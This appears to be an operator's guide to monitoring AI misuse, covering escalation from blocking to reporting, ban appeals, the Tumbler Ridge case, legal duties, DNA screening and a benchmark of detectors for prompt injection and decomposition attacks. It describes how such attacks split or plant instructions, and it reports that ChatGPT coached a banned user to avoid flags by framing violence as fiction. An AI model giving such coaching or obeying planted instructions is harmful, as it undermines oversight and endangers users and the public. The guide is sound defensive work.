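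The guidance has gaps where a small operator most needs help. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations largely test the model's own safeguards rather than the measures around it, such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI also recommends judging each version of a product separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. An operator with a website and an API should therefore run its test accounts on both.

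The operator also needs to decide in advance what it will do if a test goes badly. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends measuring risk continuously after release, so that the developer can improve its safeguards or change the product before the risk becomes unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this in their example, but call the figure arbitrary. The writing assistant's operator might decide to switch off bulk sending within a day if it catches fewer than half of its test scams, and to keep it off until a new round of tests goes better.

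## Responding to confirmed or suspected misuse

When an operator finds that flagged activity is misuse, or probably is, it has to decide what to do about the user. It can withhold one answer, call the police, or do something in between. Software can safely apply the mildest measures, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes of an innocent user's time. A person should decide whether to ban or report a user, because the user could lose their work or have the police come to their home.

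### From blocking to reporting

| Response | Evidence it needs | How to undo it | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | A high detector score | Staff release the answer, or the user asks again | They reword the request until it passes |
| Warn | One probable violation | Staff withdraw the warning and clear it from the account | They ignore it, or learn from it what the detector catches |
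| Slow down | Unusual volume, or several weak flags | The limit expires after a day | They spread the work over several accounts |
| Move to a weaker model | Repeated flags for something only the stronger model does well | Staff restore access | They split the task into parts that look harmless |
| Suspend | A probable serious violation, or signs of a stolen account | Staff lift the suspension and refund the lost days | They open or buy another account |
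| Ban | A confirmed serious violation, or lesser ones after warnings | The user wins an appeal | They return under another name, phone number or card |
| Preserve evidence | Any flag | Staff delete the copy | They delete the conversation before the detector runs |
| Report | Apparent child abuse material, or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger | Staff can send a correction, but the police may already have acted | They use a false name and hide their location |

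The operator should preserve evidence first, even though this step comes late in the table. A user who receives a warning may delete the conversation, leaving the operator with no evidence for an appeal or the police.

A suspension should usually come before a ban, and the formula for setting a detector's threshold shows why. Suppose a scam would cost its victims $500 and wrongly banning a customer would do $200 of damage. A ban then makes sense only when the chance of misuse is above 29%. If a one-day suspension costs an innocent customer $10, suspending makes sense above 2%, and the reviewer can use the day to look at the rest of the account.

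A warning should name the rule but not the words that triggered the detector. OpenAI uses warnings even for requests for child sexual abuse material, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). OpenAI may then suspend the user temporarily and, after repeated violations, remove them permanently. An operator that copies these steps must still report any actual abuse material it finds.

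Rate limits restrict scripts much more than people. With a limit of 20 messages a day, a scammer who wants to write to 400 people needs 20 days, while most ordinary users never notice the limit. Moving the user to a weaker model helps only when the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities. OpenAI does this with some cybersecurity requests, but it would do little against romance scams, because even a weak model can write convincing romantic messages.

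Ending a conversation is a step between blocking and suspending. According to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone seems persistently preoccupied with violence. OpenAI may temporarily suspend users who keep having such conversations, and will tell parents if it suspends their child's account for this.

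Automatic suspension is particularly useful at night. If four flags a night score high enough to trigger it and half are real, the operator stops two abusers and locks two innocent users out until morning. A credible complaint from a victim can also justify suspension. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman claims that OpenAI called her report about a user "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. Whatever the court decides, a small team needs someone who reads outside complaints every day and has the power to act on them.

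A ban should apply to the person, not just the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban may include closing the user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. But if an attacker has stolen the account, the operator should cancel the stolen key or password and return the account to its owner.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 63,000 bans a day, so software must have made most of the decisions.

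The appeals succeeded 10.6% of the time, but this isn't the share of bans that were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. An innocent customer with months of saved work has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer may find it quicker to open another account. Anthropic's staff may also have upheld some wrong bans or reversed some correct ones.

The overturned bans equaled about 0.4% of all bans. That would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and Anthropic had decided every appeal correctly. There were only 3.5% as many appeals as bans, and some innocent users surely gave up or didn't know they could appeal. The two totals also cover slightly different bans, since some people who appealed in January had probably been banned in December.

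If innocent users owned 1% of the roughly 11 million banned accounts whose owners didn't appeal, there would be about 152,000 wrongful bans, or 1.3% of all bans. If they owned 10.6%, there would be 1.2 million. Both totals include the 42,000 bans that were overturned, and Anthropic's figures are consistent with either.

A small operator can estimate how often its bans are wrong. Each month, someone who took no part in the original decisions reviews 20 bans chosen at random, whether or not the users appealed. If four of the 100 bans reviewed over five months look wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 10%.

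Appeals should take little time. An operator that bans five accounts a day will get about five appeals a month if its users appeal as often as Anthropic's. At 20 minutes each, those take less than two hours in total. The ban notice has to include the rule violated and the rough date, or an innocent user can't answer the accusation. A different person should decide the appeal, since the original reviewer may repeat their mistake.

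### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian authorities. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

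Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* reports that OpenAI's rule was to contact the police about an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." The company concluded that the shooter's account didn't meet this standard.

Van Rootselaar then used a second account. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* relays a report on her conversations by the magazine Mother Jones. According to that report, OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous, real shopping mall, and on the second account ChatGPT told her how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violence as fictional or hypothetical.

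On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. It discovered the second account only when her name became public, and reported that account to the RCMP too.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. OpenAI had changed its criteria over the several months before the letter. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would contact the police, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also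 promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. Seven families sued that month, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. British Columbia and the local school board sued later. By late November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

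The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints add that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer says in Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that neither politics nor public relations played any part and that the official the plaintiffs blame had no role in the decision.

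British Columbia's suit relies partly on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that established that psychotherapists may have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. The province also claims that OpenAI publicly committed to detecting and reporting threats, then carried out that work carelessly. If that claim succeeds, an operator could become liable for promising more monitoring than it carries out, so a small team should avoid overstating its monitoring.

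OpenAI replies that it is not a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to tell the police, and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. According to Infobae, it also argues that from November 2025 use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These points support OpenAI's view that nobody could have predicted this particular attack, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that the company should have reported the violent messages in June.

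No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI was at fault. On 3 December the judge ordered most of the chat logs made public, with release due on 8 December. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. On 17 December the judge is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) says that OpenAI has gone to court to resist an order for documents.

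OpenAI's ban failed in this case, although accounts usually focus on the failure to call the police. Staff had been watching the user before they banned her, but she came back on a new account that they weren't watching. When an operator bans someone for violent plans, it should therefore check for a new account from that person over the following weeks.

### How readily to call the police

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary report. The operator may also be the only one outside the user's home who has seen the threat. OpenAI's revision suggests that its old test was too strict, since people planning violence rarely describe the whole plan to a chatbot.

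Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, argues that companies shouldn't be left to decide alone whether to involve the police. She proposes that they report serious threats to a tipline, where experts would make that decision. This would suit small operators, which can't employ threat-assessment specialists. US law already requires private companies to report in other fields, and LawAI, a research institute, cites the rules on banking and child abuse material as precedents.

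In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab responds that those precedents don't fit. An operator sees a lot of violent language from novelists, gamers and people who are just angry, and must use it to predict what someone will do. Health professionals find such predictions hard even when they know a patient's history and access to weapons. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had made several mental-health visits to the home and had once seized guns there, but returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. Diab also objects that a tipline's experts would still be judging fragments of conversation without that background.

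His argument can support either side. A report would have combined what the police knew about the illness and the guns with what OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

Privacy is the other main objection. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a low threshold for reporting users to the police would encourage companies to watch them more closely, and that the same standard could spread to email and stored documents. Instead, he would require companies to publish their reporting criteria and yearly totals. People may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot if they expect a visit from the police, including some who would have benefited from the conversation.

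An unnecessary report to the police can do serious damage. Van Dort notes that police can escalate a situation just by arriving. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his son and attack officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An operator reporting a user should send both sides of the conversation, since the replies may show whether the user was writing fiction.

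The workload for the police can grow much faster than the number of attackers found. In this invented example, an operator reviews 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and five of the users will go on to attack someone:

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reported | 50 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 2 | 4 |
| Other people reported | 48 | 996 |
| Police time at 10 hours per report | 500 hours | 10,000 hours |

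With the lower threshold, police find two more attackers, but for each one they spend an extra 4,750 hours and investigate 474 other people. Many people would think this worthwhile if police could reliably stop both attacks, but the lower threshold could make everyone less safe if the extra reports left officers too busy to follow up the strongest ones.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but Rijo points out that it didn't say how many led to charges, which countries they concerned, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these details. Brinsa writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic made two voluntary reports within six weeks and has published no threshold for reporting.

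On this evidence, a small operator should adopt something close to OpenAI's revised test. Violent language alone isn't enough, but the user doesn't have to state a complete plan. Signs that should count include a real person or place, access to a weapon, and a return to the same idea over several days. If an attack seems imminent, whoever reads the conversation should call the police at once. If a threat seems credible but not imminent, two people should decide within a day whether to report it, and they can ask the police or a threat-assessment professional for advice without naming the user at first. They should record their reasons carefully whether or not they report the user.

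### What the law requires of small operators

Neither US nor Canadian law required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account, as Van Dort explains. The US Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. Canadian privacy law has a similar exception. The December ruling leaves it unclear whether the US Act covers chatbots, but the Act's emergency test is still sensible for an operator to include in its own policy and privacy notice.

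Several other duties are compulsory, and being small is often no excuse:

| Law | Main duty | Position of small operators |
|---|---|---|
| US law on reporting child abuse material | Report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it | No exemption, though maximum fines are lower for providers with fewer than 100 million monthly users |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request | No exemption by size, but it mainly covers services where users publish content |
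| EU Digital Services Act | Accept notices of illegal content, give users reasons for restrictions, and tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | These duties bind hosting services of every size. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover escape most of the extra duties on platforms |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it | No general exemption, but the regulator expects less of small, low-risk services |

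The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. Providers must report abuse material once they actually know about it, for instance because a reviewer has confirmed a flag. Van Dort notes that the law doesn't require them to search for it or monitor accounts. The maximum fine for a smaller provider is $600,000, and it rises for repeated violations. The provider must also preserve the reported material for a year, so that material must be exempt from the usual 30-day deletion.

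Operators that accept image uploads will probably find most child sexual abuse material by matching uploads against known images. Such matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same period. OpenAI explained in an earlier child-safety report that it may file several reports about the same user or image, so this total is not a count of offenders.

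Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required covered platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and weekends count. If a request arrives at six on a Friday evening, the deadline passes before anyone returns on Monday. A team that doesn't work weekends should have its software hide the image as soon as a complete request arrives, and review it afterwards. The Act clearly matters to a site like Civitai, where users publish images, but it probably doesn't cover a writing assistant whose users see only their own text.

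The Digital Services Act applies to services that store information at a user's request, and it isn't obvious which parts of a chatbot do that. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act only for certain features of its chatbot. Article 18 requires all hosting services to report threats to life, although Van Dort describes this as a duty for large platforms. A small European operator that lets users publish or share their work should assume that this duty applies. Small firms are exempt from other duties, such as running a formal complaints system, but an appeals process is worth having anyway.

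The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. Many one-to-one chatbots fall into none of these categories. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots, so an operator with British users should check the current status of that change.

In Canada, Bill C-34 would also require companies to have crisis protocols for chatbot conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament in October 2026. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* explains that it covers publicly available systems that can simulate a lasting human relationship, even if nobody designed them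 to. A storytelling game like AI Dungeon could easily qualify, while a company's internal assistant probably would not.

Laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) don't apply to small operators. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at developers of that size. Under either law, a twenty-person company that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't have to publish a safety framework or report critical incidents, though its model provider does and may ask the company for information when something goes wrong.

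### A response plan for a team without night cover

This plan assumes that two people share responsibility and nobody works nights or weekends. The times are suggestions, except where the law sets them.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Write down the thresholds for bans and police reports. Register with the CyberTipline. Save contacts for the police, the model provider and a lawyer. Tell users that nobody watches the service overnight. |
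| At any hour, automatically | Copy every flagged conversation to the evidence store. Block the highest-scoring answers and suspend the account, or only the risky feature, until a person has looked. Show the user which rule applies and how to appeal. Hide any image named in a valid removal request. |
| At any hour, if a flag or complaint suggests danger to life | Show the user local emergency numbers and ring both people's phones. Whoever answers reads the conversation and calls the police if the danger seems near. If neither answers, the account stays suspended and the case comes first in the morning. |
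| First hour of each working day | Read any danger-to-life cases, then the other suspended accounts, then complaints from outside. Lift mistaken suspensions immediately. |
| Same day | Report confirmed child abuse material and lock the evidence for a year. Cancel stolen keys and tell their owners. Decide together on credible threats that aren't urgent. |
| Within two working days | Confirm or lift the remaining suspensions. Look for the user's other accounts before announcing a ban. Tell the provider about attacks that other operators may face. |
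| Within five working days | Answer each appeal, with the person who didn't make the original decision in charge. |
| For a month after a ban for violence or serious fraud | Check new accounts each week for signs that the user has returned. |
| Monthly | Reread 20 random bans. On one Saturday night, send a test alert to both phones and time the answer. |

The phones should ring only for danger to life, or both people will soon learn to sleep through them.

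## What changes when the system is general-purpose

A response plan is useful only if the operator can recognise misuse. Companies that make DNA to order can do this fairly well, because they sell one kind of product and biologists can list many of the dangerous sequences. A *general-purpose system* is an AI system that can do many kinds of task, including tasks its operator did not plan for, so the operator can't draw up a comparable list. This makes it harder to write rules, judge flags and choose responses.

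### How DNA suppliers screen orders

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA sends a supplier the sequence and some details about the customer. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), suppliers in the main industry consortium use software to compare the sequence with curated lists of pathogen and toxin sequences, and a person reviews any order the software flags. US health department guidance, summarised in IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, recommends that suppliers also verify every customer's identity and look for warning signs such as delivery to a private address, an unusual payment method, or no clear legitimate need for the DNA.

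Such screening can produce very few flags. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports the developers' test of one system on real synthesis data. About 96% of sequences matched nothing on the hazard list, and over 99% passed. The developers estimated that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. They found no random false alarms, since every gene the system refused was closely related to a listed hazard. By comparison, the illustrative detector with a 1% false-positive rate gives one small operator 500 false flags a day.

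Suppliers can also get their rules from outside. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and will test the screening software by trying to defeat it. Suppliers must also verify their customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

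Even this narrow service has hazards that a list can miss. *CRC-Screen* notes that matching software can overlook short fragments and AI-designed proteins that work like a listed one but have a different sequence. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays a warning from Kevin Esvelt of MIT that somebody could split an order among several suppliers. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes an earlier federal standard, due on 13 October, that would require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

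### The same steps for an open-ended product

| Step | DNA supplier | Operator of a general writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A list of dangerous sequences | A policy about purposes, which can never cover every harmful one |
| Detector | Compares each order with the list | Has to interpret what the user is trying to do |
| Reviewer | A biologist who knows the field | Someone who may see a loan letter, a computer program and a virology proposal in the same hour |
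| Knowledge of the user | Name, institution and reason for the order | Often only an email address |
| Response | Hold the parcel until the customer proves a legitimate need | Block the text immediately, or act after the user already has it |

An operator can partly solve the first problem by writing specific rules for the misuse it expects and a general rule against serious harm. But a guard model applies a specific rule, such as the one on advance fees, much more consistently than a rule against "anything harmful". Each added rule also produces more false flags, so an operator that tries to list everything will soon exceed its review capacity. The general rule is better suited to periodic searches, such as summaries of each user's activity, which can reveal harms that nobody listed.

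Reviewers may lack the expertise to judge some flags even when they have the time. Suppose that 10 of the 58 flags in the two-detector example concern subjects the reviewer doesn't know, and each takes 30 minutes of reading instead of five. The day's work rises from just under five hours to nine, and the reviewer may still get the difficult cases wrong. A company of twenty can't justify hiring a virologist to judge one flag a month. It can instead refuse detailed requests about altering pathogens, because few customers of a writing assistant need that help and nobody on the staff could tell a legitimate request from a harmful one.

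Refusing a whole subject drives away more customers when they care about it. An operator that sells mainly to programmers, for example, would lose many of them if it refused everything about computer security. To avoid that, it would need at least one reviewer who understands security, or an arrangement with an outside specialist. Before adding a feature, the operator should therefore ask who would review its flags.

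Operators also have less time to respond to suspected misuse. A DNA supplier has days between an order and its delivery, so it can ask a suspicious customer for evidence before anyone is harmed. A chatbot answers in seconds, so its operator can investigate first only by blocking the answer, which also delays innocent users.

### A grant application that could serve medicine or harm

Knowledge is *dual use* when it can serve either beneficial or harmful ends. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's detectors blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. The application proposed gain-of-function research (altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property) on the virus's ability to spread and escape the immune system. Such research could help people develop vaccines and treatments, but it could also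 make the virus more dangerous.

A request for a persuasive document with a clear plan and a budget is ordinary work for a writing assistant. A vaccine researcher could honestly submit the same text as someone working on a weapon. A better detector wouldn't solve this problem, because the text doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two.

Anthropic's investigators looked into who had made the request. The application presented the work as civilian, but the research was to take place at a military institute. The request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and routed its traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. The platform's developer had also built a fallback that used another company's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator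 regained access within days.

These facts made the request more suspicious but did not prove that anyone planned harm. Anthropic describes the people in its biological cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It also recalls Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of whose thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive science. An honest answer from the user may therefore not settle the matter. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly said that people don't announce that they want to build a weapon. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes his remarks from the New York Times.

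Information about an account can help identify harmful users when the text of their requests does not. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 people who ask for help with this kind of application has a harmful purpose. If harmful and harmless users write the same text, the probability that a user flagged for that text is harmful stays at 0.1%. Now suppose that 80% of the harmful users hide their location, and 2% of the others do. Among users who hide their location, the probability rises to about 4%. This large increase justifies a closer look, but about 96 of every 100 such users would still be innocent.

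Anthropic reports two other cases in which researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, largely for therapeutic purposes. Its biological detector let most of that work through, as intended, because it was designed to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in such areas. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-access programmes, in which users first show who they are and why they need the capabilities, much as DNA suppliers check their customers.

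The argument for trusted access is convincing where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic and the legitimate users belong to identifiable institutions. But a good scientist at an obscure institution may fail the check, and someone inside a trusted laboratory may still misuse the access. Outsiders also can't assess Anthropic's judgement in these cases, since it did not name the institutions or countries and withheld most technical details.

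Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it could act without establishing what the researchers intended. For a small operator, rules against false identities, reselling and evading access controls are much easier to enforce than a rule against harmful research. But the operator still has to judge whether research is harmful, because an honest user in a supported country could submit the same grant application. The operator would then have to refuse it, allow it or send the user to the model provider's trusted-access programme.

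### Monitoring by capability

If an operator can't list every task, it could organise monitoring around the model's capabilities. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for hospitals. A hospital may use one language model to summarise a patient's stay, turn a recorded consultation into notes and write discharge instructions. It would monitor summarisation across all three tasks instead of monitoring each task separately. The paper's list of capabilities also includes translation, extracting information and the model's own safety guardrails.

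They illustrate the advantage with a hypothetical case in which the system occasionally leaves out information in each of the three tasks, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Combining the errors from all three shows that they occur when the input is over a certain length, and one change to how the hospital prepares its documents fixes the problem in every task.

Kellogg and colleagues are concerned with models that perform badly, but part of their idea carries over to misuse. Suppose an operator has three features that each normally get one jailbreak flag a week, and one week each gets three. A single feature would get three or more by chance about 8% of the time, so none of the three counts is remarkable on its own. But the operator expected three flags in total and got nine, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. A likely explanation is a new jailbreak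 that works across the whole product, and the operator can look for it before it spreads.

The analogy fails when the capability is working as it should. Omitting a patient's allergy is an error in any hospital task, but a measure of translation quality can't detect that a perfectly translated letter is part of a romance scam. Thousands of honest people also use the same capability. In such cases, grouping by capability helps only if misuse is more common among the people who use that capability.

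| Invented example | Conversations per day | Misuse among them | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole product | 50,000 | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Translation | 5,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Sending messages in bulk | 200 | 4 | 3.6 | 2 | 65% |

The detector in all three rows has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Monitoring translation separately achieves little, because so many innocent people translate things. Monitoring bulk sending gives the reviewer about six flags a day, most of them real, and finds more than a third of all misuse. A small team should therefore start by monitoring capabilities that few customers use and that can do a lot of damage, such as sending messages, running code on other people's computers or moving money.

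Some of the proposal's difficulties also carry over. Kellogg and colleagues accept that their list of capabilities is incomplete and will grow, and that very high-risk applications will probably still need human oversight and task-specific monitoring. They also warn that staff may create private uses of a model that the organisation never hears about. Customers of a public product do this all the time.

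### Harm in actions, in pieces and in planted text

A chatbot can only write a fraudulent email, while an agent with access to an email account can also find the addresses, send the message and collect the replies. A detector that looks for harmful text may miss harmful actions, because the text around them can look harmless. For example, "Send the file to this address" looks like a normal instruction even when the file contains stolen passwords.

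In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. For example, the user might ask the agent to find a company's staff portal, then to draft a notice from the IT department, and then to create an email account. Only the sequence suggests that the user is preparing to steal passwords. DNA suppliers face the same problem when someone splits an order among them, but an agent's operator can usually see all the pieces in one trace.

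A *prompt injection* is an instruction to the agent planted by somebody other than the user. Suppose a customer asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains hidden text telling the agent to forward every invoice to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the customer is the victim, like the owner of a stolen account. The operator should pause the agent, cancel any action it can still stop, tell the customer what happened and search other traces for the same text. The operator can do this only if the trace shows which words came from the user and which came from a tool.

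A coordinating agent can also give each piece of an attack to a different helper agent, so that no helper's trace shows the whole attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends watching the coordinating agent's trace, since it contains every instruction sent to the helpers. An operator that runs only one of the helpers has no access to that trace.

### The October 2026 benchmark

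Researchers at the University of Oxford built this benchmark to test detectors on both kinds of attack. It contains about 6,200 synthetic traces. A language model, Gemma 4, simulated both the agent and the results of its tool calls, so no real emails were sent and no accounts were at risk. The decomposition traces start from tasks that other researchers had already split into steps. They include ordinary multi-step tasks for comparison and a harder set that mixes innocent requests with harmful ones. The injection traces show agents that either obey a planted instruction or ignore it and finish the user's task.

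The researchers measured whether a detector raised a flag and when it first did so. They defined a *harm window* that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. One example trace has messages numbered 0 to 71. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at 25, collects passwords from the replies, and sends stolen financial data to the attacker at 68. A first flag at message 25 or 67 counts as timely. A first flag at message 1 is too early, because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at 71 is too late.

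They tried 17 detector configurations, 14 that prompted a general model and three that used guard models. The table shows four of the prompted detectors, all running on Gemma 4. AUC is again the chance of ranking a harmful trace above an innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns give the share of harmful traces in which the first flag fell inside the window.

| What the detector reads and judges | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injection | In window, split tasks | In window, injection |
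|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's latest message, judged as an action | 0.904 | 0.921 | 33% | 62% |
| The whole conversation, judged by its content | 0.960 | 0.521 | 17% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, but judging only the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 | 43% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model call has picked out | 0.953 | 0.990 | 50% | 90% |

The detectors in the second and third rows read the same conversation. Asking about the agent's action instead of the conversation's content raised the AUC on injections from 0.521 to 0.985 and lowered it by only 0.008 on split tasks. An operator that already uses a general model as a detector can make this change by editing the model's prompt.

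The size of the difference depends partly on how the researchers built the test. Every injection trace contained a planted instruction, including the innocent ones, where the agent ignored it. Both groups therefore contained the same suspicious text, which gave a content detector little basis for scoring them differently. In ordinary traffic, most tool results contain no planted text, so a content detector would still help an operator notice an attempted attack. It can't reliably show whether the agent obeyed, which the operator needs to know before deciding how to respond.

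Guard models also did worse on injections. Llama Guard 4's AUC was 0.913 on the main set of split tasks and 0.803 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's list of harms improved its results slightly on split tasks but not on injections. Its categories describe harmful content, and none covers an assistant that follows an instruction its user never gave.

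Detector size mattered much more for injections than for split tasks. A 2-billion-parameter model had an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks when it read the whole conversation. When it judged actions to detect injections, its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.98 for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. An operator may therefore need a larger detector if the agent reads email or web pages than if it works only on the user's own text.

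### Why so many flags came at the wrong time

On split tasks, the detectors that judged actions eventually flagged most of the harmful traces, but they placed their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of them. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking up a target. Two came after the agent had committed to something harmful, so the label was probably late, and one was a mistake.

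An early flag on a phishing draft is a minor failure if it goes to a reviewer. It is more serious if the software stops the agent automatically, because the draft may be part of a legitimate security exercise. A reviewer who sees only the draft may also reasonably dismiss the flag. The detector should therefore keep checking the trace and raise a second flag if the agent starts sending the message. The benchmark scores only the first flag, so it can't measure how much a second would help.

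The 33% to 50% range may also be optimistic because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to give the best timing on the test traces themselves. An operator has to choose a threshold beforehand. When the researchers did that, using separate innocent traces, the share of timely flags fell from 43% to 21% for the detector that read everything and judged the latest action, and from 50% to 38% for the one that judged selected passages.

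Human review is also too slow for most harm windows. The median window was ten messages for split tasks and two for injections. If an agent produces a message every ten seconds, the split-task window lasts less than two minutes and the injection window about 20 seconds. A flag in the earlier queue example waits 21 minutes on average, even during working hours. Software therefore has to pause the agent before the harmful action so that a reviewer can decide whether it may continue.

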